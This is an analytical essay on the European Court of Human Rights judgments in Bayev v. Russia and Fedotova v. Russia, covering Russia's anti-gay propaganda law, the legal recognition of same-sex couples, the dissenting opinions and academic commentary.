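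The Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, passed the federal law in June 2013 with no votes against. A new Article 6.21 of the Code of Administrative Offences punished people for giving minors information aimed at creating a non-traditional sexual orientation, making non-traditional relationships attractive or creating a distorted image of their "social equivalence" with traditional ones. It also punished people for imposing information on minors that aroused their interest in such relationships (§ 34). Private citizens faced fines of up to 5,000 roubles, and organisations fines of up to a million roubles or suspension for up to 90 days. The government told the Court that lawyers understood "non-traditional" to mean homosexual, and that the drafters had deliberately avoided that word (§ 48). Parliament also added such material to a list of information prohibited for children, next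 to incitement to suicide and material that makes drugs attractive (§ 32).

Nikolay Bayev stood outside a secondary school in Ryazan on 30 March 2009 with two banners, "Homosexuality is normal" and "I am proud of my homosexuality". A magistrate fined him 1,500 roubles, then about €34. In January 2012 Aleksey Kiselev and Nikolay Alekseyev, the organiser of the Moscow marches, stood outside the children's library in Arkhangelsk. Kiselev's banner said that gay teenagers killed themselves because they lacked information about their nature, and called the region's deputies "child-killers". Alekseyev's began "Children have the right to know" and listed famous Russians believed to be gay. They were fined 1,800 and 2,000 roubles. Three months later Alekseyev stood outside the St Petersburg city administration with a banner quoting the Soviet actress Faina Ranevskaya: "Homosexuality is not a perversion.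 Field hockey and ice ballet are." A magistrate fined him 5,000 roubles (§§ 10–18).

On the day of Bayev's protest, Irina Fedotova displayed posters with the same two slogans near a Ryazan school, and she too received a fine. The UN Human Rights Committee upheld her complaint in *Fedotova v. Russian Federation* (2012), which the Court quoted at § 40. This is a different case from *Fedotova and Others v. Russia*, the later Strasbourg judgment on same-sex couples. The Committee recognised the authorities' role in protecting minors and was willing to assume that Fedotova wanted to draw children into a discussion of homosexuality. It still found that Russia had not shown why it needed to punish her for expressing her sexual identity "and seeking understanding for it". It called the Ryazan provision ambiguous and discriminatory.

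The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommended in June 2013 that Russia and other states repeal such laws. The Commission noted in its opinion, quoted at § 36, that the memorandum accompanying the Russian bill contained no evidence of harm to minors.

### What the Constitutional Court conceded

Russia's Constitutional Court dismissed complaints about the Ryazan and St Petersburg laws as inadmissible in 2010 and 2013. On 23 September 2014 it considered the federal law on the merits and upheld it, with more careful reasoning than the government later offered in Strasbourg (§ 25). The Constitutional Court denied that the law censured homosexuality. It said that teachers, doctors and others could still give children information in a neutral educational, artistic or historical context, and that the law punished only people who acted intentionally.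 It said the law's purpose was to protect children from information that might lead them into non-traditional relationships and so prevent them from building families "as these are traditionally understood in Russia".

The Constitutional Court acknowledged that the possible effect of such information on a child's future life had "not been proven beyond doubt". It held that parliament could still presume a threat, especially since the restriction concerned only information targeted at a particular age group. This was a limited concession, because legislatures often act on risks that nobody has proved beyond doubt, and the judges did not say that there was no evidence. However, they did not cite any evidence of such an effect.

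The judges also relied on public hostility. The constitution guaranteed equal rights regardless of sexual orientation, they wrote, but this did not yet guarantee that the public saw gay people as equals. They argued that a child who absorbed values that most Russians rejected, and that parents often found unacceptable, might become estranged from society and family. They applied this reasoning even to speech meant to overcome negative attitudes towards gay people. On that view, the more widespread a prejudice is, the stronger the reason to ban speech against it.

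### Reviewing the law itself

Russia accepted that it had interfered with the activists' freedom of expression (§ 45). The activists argued that the laws were too vague to meet the requirement of lawfulness. A ruling on that ground could have ended the case early, but Russia could then have redrafted the ban more precisely. The Court agreed that the terms were vague (§ 76) but treated this as secondary to whether such laws were necessary at all (§ 63).

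The Court therefore reviewed the laws as general measures. It took this method from *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), a case about Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio. The judges look mainly at the choices behind a rule, including how well parliament and the national courts examined the need for it, and treat the individual case as an illustration of how the rule works in practice. The more convincing the general justification, the less weight they give to hardship in one case. This can help a state, as it helped Britain. But it also meant that Russia could not win merely by showing that Bayev had chosen a provocative place to stand, or settle the dispute by cancelling a few small fines.

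The method should have led the Court to examine the Russian debate closely, but the judges did not assess the proceedings in the Duma. They quoted the Constitutional Court's 2014 ruling at length in their account of the facts but answered it directly on only a few points, mainly the exception for neutral information.

### Why the Court tested the moral aim first

The government claimed the wide margin of appreciation that states generally have when speech may offend people's intimate convictions on morals or religion (§ 45). If the Court had accepted this claim at the outset, it would have examined the government's argument deferentially just because the government had called it moral.

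At § 66, the Court cited *Alekseyev* and found a clear European consensus that people may openly identify themselves as gay and promote their own rights. This removed the usual reason for a wide margin of appreciation on moral issues. The Court also held that it had to examine the aim behind the government's claim that this was a sensitive moral issue before deciding how wide the margin was. It asked whether a government could rely on morals at all in a case about "facets of the applicants' existence and identity" and the essence of free expression.

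In its moral argument, the government assumed that society could not accept homosexuality and still maintain family values. The Court saw no reason to think the two incompatible (§ 67). It increasingly counted same-sex couples as families in its case law, and gay people kept applying to it because they wanted to marry, become parents or adopt. The government had not shown how speech about homosexuality would devalue existing "traditional families" or compromise their future.

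At § 68 the Court repeated the rule from *Smith and Grady* that predisposed bias cannot by itself justify unequal treatment. Following several later judgments, it applied the same rule to "references to traditions or general assumptions in a particular country". A government therefore could not avoid the rule by describing its citizens' attitudes as tradition.

The Court found the bias in the legislation itself (§ 69). In *Smith and Grady* the evidence of bias had come from a survey of soldiers, and in *Alekseyev* the evidence of motive came largely from a mayor's remarks. Here the judges pointed to the law's phrase about a distorted image of "social equivalence". Parliament had made it an offence to give children the impression that gay and straight relationships were socially equal, and had called that impression distorted. The Court later said more bluntly that the legislation "states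 the inferiority of same-sex relationships" (§ 90). The judges considered attempts to liken homosexuality to paedophilia "even more unacceptable", and cited St Petersburg's decision to penalise the promotion of both in one law.

This evidence has a weakness that the Court did not discuss. The words it quoted at § 69 came from the federal law, which parliament passed after magistrates had imposed all the fines, and from a Constitutional Court ruling on the St Petersburg law. The provisions under which magistrates fined Bayev and Kiselev contained no such phrase. But they singled out homosexuality, and the Constitutional Court had defended the later laws by arguing that traditional relationships deserved priority, so the inference was reasonable.

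A more serious objection is that a parliament may prefer marriage between a man and a woman without being prejudiced. The Court itself still allowed states to reserve marriage for opposite-sex couples. But the Russian law punished people who told children that same-sex relationships were just as good as opposite-sex ones, which goes further than giving one kind of relationship a legal status.

The government also defended the ban by asserting that most Russians disapproved of homosexuality and resented any display of same-sex relations. The Court did not dispute this (§ 70). It accepted that popular sentiment can matter a great deal to an argument about morals, but distinguished support for extending rights from support for narrowing them. It then repeated the principle it had applied in *Alekseyev*, that a minority's rights cannot depend on the majority's acceptance. A mayor and his officials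 had imposed Moscow's bans, whereas a nearly unanimous parliament and a constitutional court supported the propaganda ban, but this difference did not change the result.

The Court rejected the moral justification altogether at § 71. It did not later specify how wide the margin under Article 10 was, and held at § 84 only that Russia had overstepped it.

### Health, population and children

The government argued that same-sex relations carried greater health risks than the traditional family, particularly HIV, and slowed population growth (§ 48). The Family and Demography Foundation, an intervener, added that gay men were more prone to suicide and depression. The Court answered that nothing on the banners encouraged reckless behaviour, and that objective information about risks was indispensable to preventing disease (§ 72). It added that population growth depended on factors such as prosperity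 and childcare, that silence about same-sex relationships would not reverse a decline, and that society approved of heterosexual couples whether or not they had children (§ 73).

The main reason for the laws was to protect minors. The government said the activists had chosen places where children would see them in order to impose a "homosexual lifestyle" on them. It also said that calling homosexuality normal put psychological pressure on children and intruded on parents' responsibilities (§§ 46–47). The activists admitted that they had picked the places deliberately, partly to protest against the laws, and said they considered places where minors went appropriate for a message of tolerance (§ 52).

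The Court first noted how far the ban reached (§ 75). Alekseyev's last protest took place outside a city administration building, not in a place set aside for children, so the chance that a minor might pass by seemed to be enough for the ban to apply. The exception for neutral information did not help much in practice, because the authorities could treat any statement without a negative tone as positive. Magistrates had punished people for saying that homosexuality was natural or not a perversion. A teacher would have had difficulty saying anything true about homosexuality that the authorities would accept as neutral.

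The Court answered the claim that such statements could turn children gay by quoting its finding in *Alekseyev* that it had no evidence of harm, and added that Russia's position had not evolved since. The government could not explain how someone might entice a minor into a "homosexual lifestyle", "let alone" offer scientific evidence that outside influence can change sexual orientation (§ 78). The Constitutional Court had let parliament presume the harm, but the Strasbourg Court required the government to substantiate it.

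The government also warned of sexual exploitation of minors. The Court replied that children need the same protection from abuse by people of the opposite sex, and that Russian criminal law already prohibited lecherous acts against minors and showing them pornography, whatever the offender's orientation. It added that assuming minors were more at risk in a homosexual context would itself show predisposed bias (§ 79).

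The Court found at § 83 that the laws did not advance the protection of morals. It accepted the protection of health and of the rights of others as legitimate aims, but found the laws "likely to be counterproductive" in achieving them. It added that, "above all", the authorities reinforced stigma and encouraged homophobia by passing such laws.

Cannoot and Poppelwell-Scevak (2017), two researchers at Ghent University, write that the Court addressed only the legitimacy of the aims, and that this sent Russia a strong signal. Their description fits the Court's reasoning on morals, but it fits less well for health and children, where the Court objected that the ban did not work and was too broad.

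### Judge Dedov's dissent

Dmitry Dedov, Russia's judge at the European Court of Human Rights from 2013 to 2022, voted against both findings of a violation. He argued that the Court had misunderstood the case, which he saw as a conflict of rights, with the activists' freedom of expression on one side and children's private life and their parents' convictions on the other. The Court weighs the two interests when it decides between a newspaper and someone whose privacy the newspaper has invaded. Dedov wrote that it had "completely refused" to do so here and had analysed a free speech complaint as if it were a discrimination case. In his view, the Court was not being asked whether the majority should accept homosexuality as normal.

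He based much of this on precedent. *Handyside* gave states a wider margin on morals. The Court had let Italy take a minority position in Europe on embryo research in *Parrillo v. Italy* (2015) and on classroom crucifixes in *Lautsi and Others v. Italy* (2011), so being alone did not necessarily mean that Russia had violated the European Convention. He also cited *Kaos GL v. Turkey* (2016), in which the Court accepted that a state could keep a gay association's magazine from minors, although Turkey lost because it had seized the whole issue. He complained that the majority had done no comparative research for this case and had not considered the best interests of the child or the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. He added that *Alekseyev* had not involved protests outside a school or a children's library.

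The Court considered parents' rights in three paragraphs but did not weigh them against the activists' rights, because it found that the banners had taken nothing away from parents. The charge that it refused to balance is therefore only partly right. It found that the activists had not tried to interact with minors or intrude into their private space, and that the banners did not offer tuition (§ 80). It said that even if the duty to respect parents' views went beyond the school curriculum, those views could not take automatic priority everywhere, and that the Convention gives nobody a right to avoid opinions contrary to their own (§ 81). The banners were not inaccurate, sexually explicit or aggressive, and parents remained free to guide their children according to their own convictions (§ 82). The Court contrasted the banners with the leaflets in *Vejdeland and Others v. Sweden* (2012),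 homophobic material given to young people, which the Swedish courts had found needlessly offensive.

Dedov replied that private life does not depend on physical space, and that the protests were an "intrusion into a perception of a lifestyle". By that reasoning, any street poster that contradicted what parents taught at home would interfere with their rights, and a state could suppress most political and religious speech where children might see it. This would largely undo the holding in *Handyside* that free expression covers ideas that offend or disturb.

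He had a stronger point about the Court's lack of attention to children and to the places the activists had chosen. The Court was generous in saying that the activists did not seek to interact with minors, since Alekseyev's banner outside a children's library began with children's right to know. The Court also found the messages not inaccurate without checking Kiselev's statistic about teenage suicide, and "child-killers" was a fairly aggressive term for deputies. It cited no research when it held that if minors adopted ideas of diversity, equality and tolerance, this "could only be conducive to social cohesion" (§ 82). Russia carried the burden of proof because it was restricting speech, so the Court could have found that Russia had not met that burden without making the claim about social cohesion.

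A law that applied only at school gates and covered all sexual topics equally would have been harder to reject on these grounds. Dedov described the Russian law in nearly those terms, as a limit on promoting "any sexual relations" to children, and pointed to a separate rule against images that arouse their interest in sex. But the Constitutional Court had acknowledged that the ban did not cover the promotion of immoral conduct in traditional relationships (§ 25), and magistrates also applied it outside schools, as with the St Petersburg fine. Dedov himself thought the question of whether the authorities had applied the law correctly in that case needed clarifying.

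In his dissent, Dedov also claimed that the idea that same-sex relations are normal makes children ready to engage in them out of curiosity, and that the demonstrations made children more vulnerable to sexual abuse. He wrote that up to 50,000 children a year were victims of sexual abuse in Russia, that up to 30 per cent of them were boys, and that all the offenders were men. He concluded that the law was entitled to single out same-sex relations. Even if the figures are right, he offered no evidence connecting the abuse with the display of a banner. The same figures also imply that about 70 per cent of the victims were girls abused by men, so his reasoning would give a stronger case for banning the promotion of heterosexuality than for banning the promotion of same-sex relations.

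Laurens Lavrysen protested against Judge Dedov's opinion in *Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017) on the academic blog Strasbourg Observers. He called it blatantly homophobic and unworthy of a judge at the Court. His legal objection was that Dedov had ignored the narrow margin of appreciation that applies to differences based on sexual orientation. He conceded that Dedov's argument about the margin, though it misrepresented the case law, would have been an elegant way to find no violation if Dedov had stopped there.

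Armas-Cardona (2017), in *Striking down Russia's anti-gay propaganda law*, was calmer about Dedov's opinion. A human rights lawyer who worked on LGBT issues in Armenia, he thought the legal argument "seems reasonable at first" but found the evidence for its factual claims "flimsy at best". The best defence he could offer was that children are extremely vulnerable, that parents and governments must protect them from danger, and that Dedov counted homosexuality among the dangers. This defence depends on the premise that homosexuality is a danger, which the government had failed to prove. His post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk! has the subtitle "A Window into an Illiberal World View", and he considered the opinion worth studying because many people in Eastern Europe share its outlook.

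### Was the judgment too dismissive?

Some people who welcomed the result disliked the way the Court reached it. In their 2018 note in the *Harvard Human Rights Journal*, titled "More Didactic Than Persuasive?", Kushtrim Istrefi and Emma Irving argued that the Court had lectured Russia and brushed its arguments aside. They thought a more restrained judgment that paid more attention to the legal reasons would have served human rights better. Cannoot and Poppelwell-Scevak noticed the same tone but approved of it. They wrote that the Court could even seem to be ridiculing the government's arguments, and praised the judgment as straightforward and well reasoned. Armas-Cardona also thought the majority was right to dismiss the claim about enticing minors, since Russia had no evidence for it.

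The Court had some reason to be curt about that claim, because it had rejected it seven years earlier and Russia had added nothing new. But the Constitutional Court's ruling was the most considered defence of the law that any Russian institution had produced, and its argument that children would suffer from other people's hostility needed more than a general statement about majorities. The Strasbourg Court could have replied by citing *Smith and Grady*, where it had expected the army to discipline soldiers who harassed gay colleagues. Similarly, a state that fears children will be ostracised for tolerant views can act against the ostracism.

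The Court's reasoning on discrimination was also thin. Armas-Cardona was surprised that it took up only six short paragraphs. The Court had already used the idea of predisposed bias to reject the moral argument under Article 10, so under Article 14 it mostly referred back to that reasoning (§ 91). This partly supports Dedov's complaint about mixing the two analyses, although separating them would hardly have changed the outcome, because the law punished favourable speech about same-sex relationships but not about heterosexual ones.

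Kirsten Sjøvoll, a media lawyer writing in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, was more concerned about the limits of the protection. Because the Court had stressed that the banners were inoffensive and not sexually explicit, Sjøvoll inferred that states may still restrict speech that a group of people finds particularly offensive. *Alekseyev* had left the same uncertainty by relying on the marchers' modest plans.

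Cannoot and Poppelwell-Scevak warned against reading the judgment as a step towards same-sex marriage. The Court had mentioned the need to recognise and protect same-sex couples in law, but only while explaining why family values and the acceptance of gay people were compatible (§ 67). The activists had asked Russia to stop fining them for what they said, whereas couples seeking legal status would be asking it to create something that most Russians opposed.

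## Why did the Court require Russia to recognise same-sex couples when most Russians objected?

Three same-sex couples who had tried to marry in Russia complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Russian law gave their relationships no recognition of any kind. A Chamber unanimously upheld their complaint in *Case of Fedotova and Others v. Russia* (2021). Russia asked for a rehearing, and the Grand Chamber reached the same result by fourteen votes to three in *Case of Fedotova and Others v. Russia* (2023).

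The claim in *Fedotova* was harder than those in *Alekseyev* and *Bayev*, because the couples needed parliament to pass a law that the Convention does not mention. Article 12 gives the right to marry to "men and women" according to national laws, and the Chamber acknowledged that Article 8, on private and family life, does not expressly oblige states to recognise same-sex couples (Chamber judgment, § 49). In *Alekseyev* the Court had said that the right to campaign for gay rights differed fundamentally from the rights themselves.

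### The refusals

Irina Fedotova and Irina Shipitko gave notice of marriage in Moscow on 12 May 2009, and the register office refused them the same day. Two other couples, Dmitriy Chunosov and Yaroslav Yevtushenko, and Ilmira Shaykhraznova and Yelena Yakovleva, gave notice in St Petersburg on 28 June 2013, and the office there rejected both notices the next day (§§ 24–25). Officials relied on the Family Code, which describes marriage as a voluntary union between a man and a woman.

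The Russian courts agreed with the officials. A Moscow court added that the notice form had one field for "he" and one for "she", so two women could not use it (§ 29). A town court in the Lipetsk region held that same-sex marriage went against national and religious traditions and the ban on promoting homosexuality (§ 34). Russia's Constitutional Court had ruled in a separate case in 2006 that the main purpose of the family was to have and raise children and that the state had no duty to recognise same-sex unions (§ 44). In 2020 Russia amended its constitution to protect marriage as a union between a man and a woman.

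The couples had asked for marriage because Russian law offered no other status. In May 2016 a single judge in Strasbourg declared their complaint under Article 12, the right to marry, inadmissible, and that decision was final (§§ 82–84). The Court still had to decide whether Russia was obliged to offer them some legal status, whatever it was called.

The applicants listed practical losses (§ 104). One partner could not take leave to care for the other, refuse to testify against the other in a criminal trial or visit the other freely in prison. The rules on maintenance after a separation did not apply to same-sex couples. Two Russian organisations that intervened added that the authorities did not treat a same-sex partner as family when they expelled a foreigner (§ 132). The government replied that anyone in Russia could write a will, take out a mortgage and visit a hospital patient, whatever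 their marital status (§ 117).

The Council of Europe ended Russia's membership on 16 March 2022, before the Grand Chamber decided the case. Twelve days later, the Russian government wrote that it saw no need for a hearing. The Court kept its jurisdiction over events before 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention. Two applicants, Shipitko and Yakovleva, did not answer the Court's letters, so the Court struck out their complaints and continued with those of the other four applicants. It cancelled the hearing and decided the case on written arguments.

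### How the Court built the duty

In 2010, in *Schalk and Kopf v. Austria*, the European Court of Human Rights had rejected a similar claim by two men who complained that Austria did not let them marry and had for years offered them no alternative. The Court held that Austria did not have to let them marry, and for the time being it left the matter to national law. It reasoned that the drafters of the Convention must have chosen the words "men and women" in Article 12 deliberately, because almost every other article gives rights to "everyone" (§ 55). It also noted that only six of the forty-seven member states then allowed same-sex marriage (§ 58) and that the social and cultural meaning of marriage differed widely between societies (§ 62).

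The rest of the judgment helped later applicants more than it helped Schalk and Kopf. The Court accepted that a same-sex couple living together in a stable relationship has a "family life" and not only a private life (§ 94). It also held that such a couple needs legal recognition and protection much as a different-sex couple does (§ 99). But Austria had introduced registered partnerships on 1 January 2010, while the case was pending, so the Court asked only whether it should have done so earlier. The Court saw an "emerging European consensus" towards legal recognition, but most states did not yet provide it, so it allowed Austria a margin of appreciation over timing (§§ 105–106). It did not decide whether a state that gave same-sex couples no legal recognition would breach the Convention (§ 103).

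Austria won this part of the case by four votes to three. The dissenters, Judges Rozakis, Spielmann and Jebens, thought the majority had contradicted itself. They argued that if the couple were a family, the state owed them at least some of the protection any family should have. Austria had relied mainly on its margin of appreciation and had given no reason for treating the couple differently. The dissenters thought the margin could apply only after a state had given such a reason.

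In *Vallianatos and Others v. Greece* (2013), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held, by sixteen votes to one, that Greece had discriminated against same-sex couples by creating civil unions for different-sex couples only. Greece argued that the law was meant to protect children born outside marriage and that same-sex couples could not have biological children together. The Court answered that the law also covered couples without children, and that parliament could have included special rules for children without excluding same-sex couples (§§ 88–89).

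The Court deliberately kept the Greek ruling narrow. The applicants had objected to their exclusion from an existing scheme, so the Court did not decide whether a state had to create one (§ 75). But it also held that official recognition has an "intrinsic value" for a couple, however few legal benefits come with it (§ 81). That finding later weakened Russia's argument about wills and mortgages, because private contracts do not give a couple official recognition.

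Meanwhile, more states were giving same-sex couples legal recognition. Nineteen did so in 2013 and twenty-four out of forty-seven in 2015, which the Court called a "thin majority". That year the Court held in *Oliari and Others v. Italy* that Italy had breached Article 8 by having no legal framework for such couples. By 2023 thirty states recognised them; eighteen allowed same-sex marriage and twelve offered only another status (§§ 173–175). Russia and sixteen other states gave them no legal recognition.

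The Grand Chamber drew on the earlier rulings and the count. It confirmed that states have a positive obligation to provide a legal framework that gives same-sex couples "adequate recognition and protection" (*Fedotova*, § 178). It relied on its long-standing view that the Convention is a "living instrument", which judges must interpret in the light of present-day conditions (§ 167). It also cited other international bodies, including the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which had advised in 2017 that states in its system must open all their existing legal institutions, including marriage, to same-sex couples.

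Russia objected that under the treaty it had signed, only a man and a woman could marry, and that any new duty required a new protocol, a supplementary treaty that states are free to join (§§ 109–111). This was a reasonable argument against a duty to let same-sex couples marry, but the Grand Chamber replied that neither it nor the Chamber had imposed that duty (§ 155).

### A narrow margin and a wider one

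The Court then gave states less latitude over whether to recognise same-sex couples than over how to do so. Their margin is "significantly reduced" on whether to grant recognition (§ 187), because recognition concerns a particularly important part of a person's identity and most states already provide it. It is "more extensive" on the form of recognition and the rights that come with it (§ 188), since the thirty states had not agreed on either. A state may therefore keep marriage for a man and a woman and create a civil partnership for same-sex couples.

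A national majority keeps some influence under this arrangement, but it cannot deny same-sex couples all legal status. Voters who care about the traditional meaning of marriage can preserve it, and their parliament can decide much of what a partnership includes. The Chamber had written that a state could take its "specific social and cultural context" into account when it chose the form of recognition (Chamber judgment, § 56).

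Whatever form of legal recognition a state chooses must be adequate, but the Court said little about what that means. It mentioned maintenance, taxation, inheritance and duties of mutual assistance as matters that a legal framework would usefully cover (§ 190). *'Until social norms say I do'* (Poppelwell-Scevak, 2023) criticised this as too vague to guide either couples or governments. Poppelwell-Scevak was one of the two Ghent researchers who had praised *Bayev*, and she had co-written an intervention in *Fedotova* that asked the Court to specify the core rights.

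She also disputed how the Court counted states. Ten of the thirty offered same-sex couples marriage but no other form of legal recognition. She would leave those ten out, because the Court refuses to derive a right to marry from Article 8 and so, in her view, should not use marriage laws to show agreement under that article. That would leave twenty of forty-seven states, less than half. Her rule seems too strict, since a country that lets two women marry plainly recognises them as a couple. But her complaint points to a real imbalance, because the Court relied partly on the growing number of marriage laws to establish a duty to offer something less than marriage.

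### The traditional family and the protection of minors

Russia had offered same-sex couples no form of recognition, so even under the wider margin it needed a good reason. The Court asked whether the state had struck a fair balance between the couples' interests and the community's, and considered three interests that Russia had put forward.

One of Russia's justifications was protecting the traditional family. The Court called support for such families legitimate and even praiseworthy, and accepted that protecting them could in principle justify treating people differently because of their sexual orientation (§ 207). It had dismissed Russia's public morals argument in *Bayev*, but it took this one more seriously. Still, Russia had to show how recognising same-sex couples would harm traditional families, and it could not. Men and women would remain free to marry and have children as before,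 and other couples would not lose any rights (§ 212).

The government had also told the Chamber that official recognition would promote homosexuality to minors, the argument behind the propaganda law. It did not explicitly repeat the argument before the Grand Chamber, which still rejected it, citing *Bayev* (§§ 220–223).

### The feelings of the majority

Russia's remaining argument was that its people did not want same-sex couples to be recognised. It first gave the Chamber a 2015 poll by the Russian Public Opinion Research Center (Chamber judgment, § 35). In it, 20% of respondents considered homosexuality a medical disease, 15% considered it "a social disease", and 20% thought gay people were dangerous and should be isolated from society. Opposition to same-sex marriage had risen from 38% in 1995 to 80% in 2015. The government offered these figures as a reason to withhold recognition, but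 the wish to isolate people from society looks more like evidence of the bias that the Court had refused to accept as a justification since *Smith and Grady*.

The Chamber gave two answers. It first repeated the distinction from *Bayev* between relying on popular support to extend rights and relying on it to deny them (Chamber judgment, § 52). It then argued that Russia could respect both the couples and the public, because most Russians opposed only same-sex marriage and were "not against other forms of legal acknowledgment" (§ 56). The second answer was weak because the poll figures concerned marriage and general attitudes, and did not show that Russians would accept civil partnerships. It also implied that a broader objection might have deserved more weight.

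Russia also argued more broadly that its society was not ready to recognise same-sex couples and that national authorities could best judge when it would be. It told the Grand Chamber that 2021 surveys, by the independent Levada Centre and others, showed that 69% of Russians were intolerant of gay people and opposed any form of recognition for same-sex couples. According to Levada, 59% thought gay people should not have the same rights as heterosexuals (§§ 116–118). Russia asked the Court to take public attitudes into account as it had in *Oliari*, where most Italians favoured recognition. The Grand Chamber answered that Italian opinion had not been decisive (§ 215).

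The Grand Chamber concluded that the negative or even hostile attitude of the heterosexual majority "cannot be set against" the couples' interest in recognition (§ 219). It recalled what the Court had said about majorities in *Young, James and Webster* and about predisposed bias in *Smith and Grady* (§§ 216–217), and applied the principle from *Barankevich* that a minority's exercise of its rights cannot depend on the majority's acceptance (§ 218). It did not question the surveys or repeat the Chamber's claim that Russians opposed only marriage.

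This goes further than *Dudgeon*, where the Court had treated public opinion as relevant but insufficient. Judges looking for a fair balance normally weigh the community's wishes against the individual's. In *Fedotova* they gave the majority's hostility no weight, however widespread it was. The government could still rely on harm to families or children, but it had to prove that harm and had failed to.

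The principle from *Barankevich* protects a minority's exercise of a right it already has. Nobody doubted that Barankevich had freedom of religion or that Alekseyev had freedom of assembly. In *Fedotova*, however, the parties disagreed about whether the right to recognition existed, and the principle cannot settle that. The Court had settled it forty paragraphs earlier, relying on its own precedents and the laws of thirty states. Anyone who rejects that step will find the Court's answer to the majority's objections unconvincing, even if the principle is sound.

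The Court could have examined where the hostility came from. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, who intervened in the case, said that acceptance of sexual minorities declined in countries whose leaders promoted homophobic policies, and that legal recognition had been shown to reduce intolerance (§§ 124–125). Two other interveners pointed to the propaganda laws and to attacks that went unpunished (§ 139). If they were right, Russia was defending its law by citing opinions that its policies had helped to form. The Court noted that many bodies saw recognition as a way to combat prejudice (§ 181), but it did not use this to answer the surveys. The principle it chose has the advantage of also applying where no government encouraged the hostility.

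### The separate opinions

The Chamber had unanimously found a violation of Article 8. Even Judge Dedov, who had dissented strongly in *Bayev*, agreed, and the judges differed only on the lawyers' fees. The Grand Chamber was more divided.

Judge Darian Pavli, joined by Judge Iulia Motoc, fully agreed that Russia had breached Article 8, but he objected to the Court's refusal to decide whether Russia had also discriminated against the couples in breach of Article 14. The Court refused by thirteen votes to four, according to *Strasbourg, Russia and the Right to Same-Sex Marriage* (Cranmer, 2023). Pavli thought inequality was central to the case, since sexual orientation was the only reason Russia had denied the couples any status, and he listed at least nine paragraphs in which the majority had relied on equality. He wrote that majorities could hold their own views about what makes a good marriage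 but could not impose them in a way that excluded a minority from the law.

Pavli also had a practical reason for wanting the Court to examine discrimination. He expected future disputes to concern the gap between the reduced margin and the wider one, when a state creates a partnership but leaves out, for example, a pension or a tax allowance. Under Article 14, as the Court had applied it in *Vallianatos*, the government would have to prove that excluding same-sex couples from the benefit was necessary. Pavli argued that the wider margin under Article 8 could not release states from that burden. Poppelwell-Scevak agreed that the Court should have examined discrimination, and would extend that analysis to marriage.

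Judge Krzysztof Wojtyczek, the Polish judge, based his dissent on the limits of the Court's power. The Convention requires states to hold free elections for their legislatures, and he inferred that only elected parliaments may make basic rules on fundamental social questions. He summed this up as "no social transformation without representation". If states wanted to add a right, they could adopt a protocol, as they had done at least six times, and each state could decide whether and when to join. A nation that dislikes a ruling of its constitutional court can amend its constitution, but overruling the Strasbourg court by treaty would require every member state's consent. He concluded that international judges should be more restrained than national ones.

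He said the principle that a minority's rights must not depend on acceptance by the majority was a truism that missed the point, because the Court was adding a right to the Convention, not protecting the exercise of an existing one. He also asked his colleagues why, if they held to that principle, a minority's rights should depend on whether most states had accepted them in their own laws.

This is the best objection to the judgment. The Court can answer that it used the laws of most other states to interpret the vague phrase "respect for private and family life", while Russia used the feelings of most of its citizens to justify an exception. But this answer is incomplete. Schalk and Kopf lost in 2010 partly because too few parliaments had recognised same-sex couples, although they needed recognition no less than Fedotova did. Wojtyczek's proposed protocol also has a serious weakness, because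 it would bind only the states that joined it and so leave couples unprotected in the countries where they were most unpopular. Poppelwell-Scevak thought it naive to expect states that actively excluded same-sex couples to agree to such a treaty.

Wojtyczek did not see how Russia could already have been at fault in January 2010, when Fedotova and Shipitko lost their last appeal in Moscow. A few months later, the Court held that Austria could not be blamed for waiting until that same month to act. The majority considered whether Russian law had changed since the applications (§§ 192–193), which allowed it to take account of the following twelve years, but it did not say when the breach had begun. Wojtyczek also pointed out, as a supporter of same-sex marriage could, that the Court described same-sex and different-sex couples as similar in their need for recognition yet allowed states to reserve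 marriage for different-sex couples.

Finally, he denied that a judgment against a state that had left the Convention could serve as a precedent. Russia had lost interest in pleading the case, he wrote, and nobody had presented the interests of the other states that did not recognise same-sex couples. Russia did file written arguments, but it did not take part in the planned hearing. The Court did not share his view of the judgment's authority and confirmed the duty in a case against Romania in May 2023, as Strasbourg Observers (2024) reported.

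Judge Alena Poláčková dissented over the composition of the Grand Chamber, not over same-sex couples. She argued that it was unlawfully composed because Mikhail Lobov, the judge elected in respect of Russia, took part in the final vote on 12 October 2022. His office had ceased to exist on 16 September. She cited a precedent from Greece's withdrawal at the end of 1970, after which the Greek judge could no longer sit in a pending Belgian case. The Court's rules do not allow abstention, so after agreeing that the Court had jurisdiction, she voted against every other point. Only two of the seventeen judges therefore rejected the duty to recognise same-sex couples, although the vote was fourteen to three.

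Lobov, the second of them, thought the Court should have dismissed the application from Fedotova and Shipitko immediately after *Schalk and Kopf*, on which they had modelled it. Instead, the Court had left it pending for more than ten years and then used it to abandon the precedent. He accused the couples of suing for a right to marry that did not exist, when they could have complained about a particular loss in tax or social security. He also doubted that all of them had a family life. According to the government, two of the couples had separated, and Chunosov had married another man in Denmark (§ 86). The majority had replied that such changes might result from living without recognition (§ 90).

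In his view, thirty states did not amount to a consensus. They made up less than two thirds of the member states when the case went to the Grand Chamber, and the other seventeen had almost half of the total population. He argued that the majority had replaced consensus with the "more slippery" idea of a trend, and had defended pluralism within each country while imposing a single approach on the continent. He added that none of the international texts quoted in the judgment imposed a general duty to recognise same-sex couples. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Inter-American Court's advisory opinion, although the opinion concerned a different treaty, to which Russia was not a party.

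### Was this a new right?

Supporters of recognition outside the Court disagreed in the same way. In *The many troubles of the Fedotova judgment* (2023), on the academic blog Verfassungsblog, Zuzana Vikarská wrote that as a proponent of equality she did not object to the result, but that as a human rights lawyer she was alarmed. She argued that *Oliari* had concerned Italy alone, and that the Court had created a general right only in *Fedotova*, based on a trend that fell short of consensus. She warned that the judges, having lowered the threshold once, might later override the wording of Article 12 in the same way. She would have preferred the Court to wait for a European consensus on equal treatment, including marriage, and meanwhile to decide complaints about particular disadvantages as discrimination cases, as it had in *Vallianatos*.

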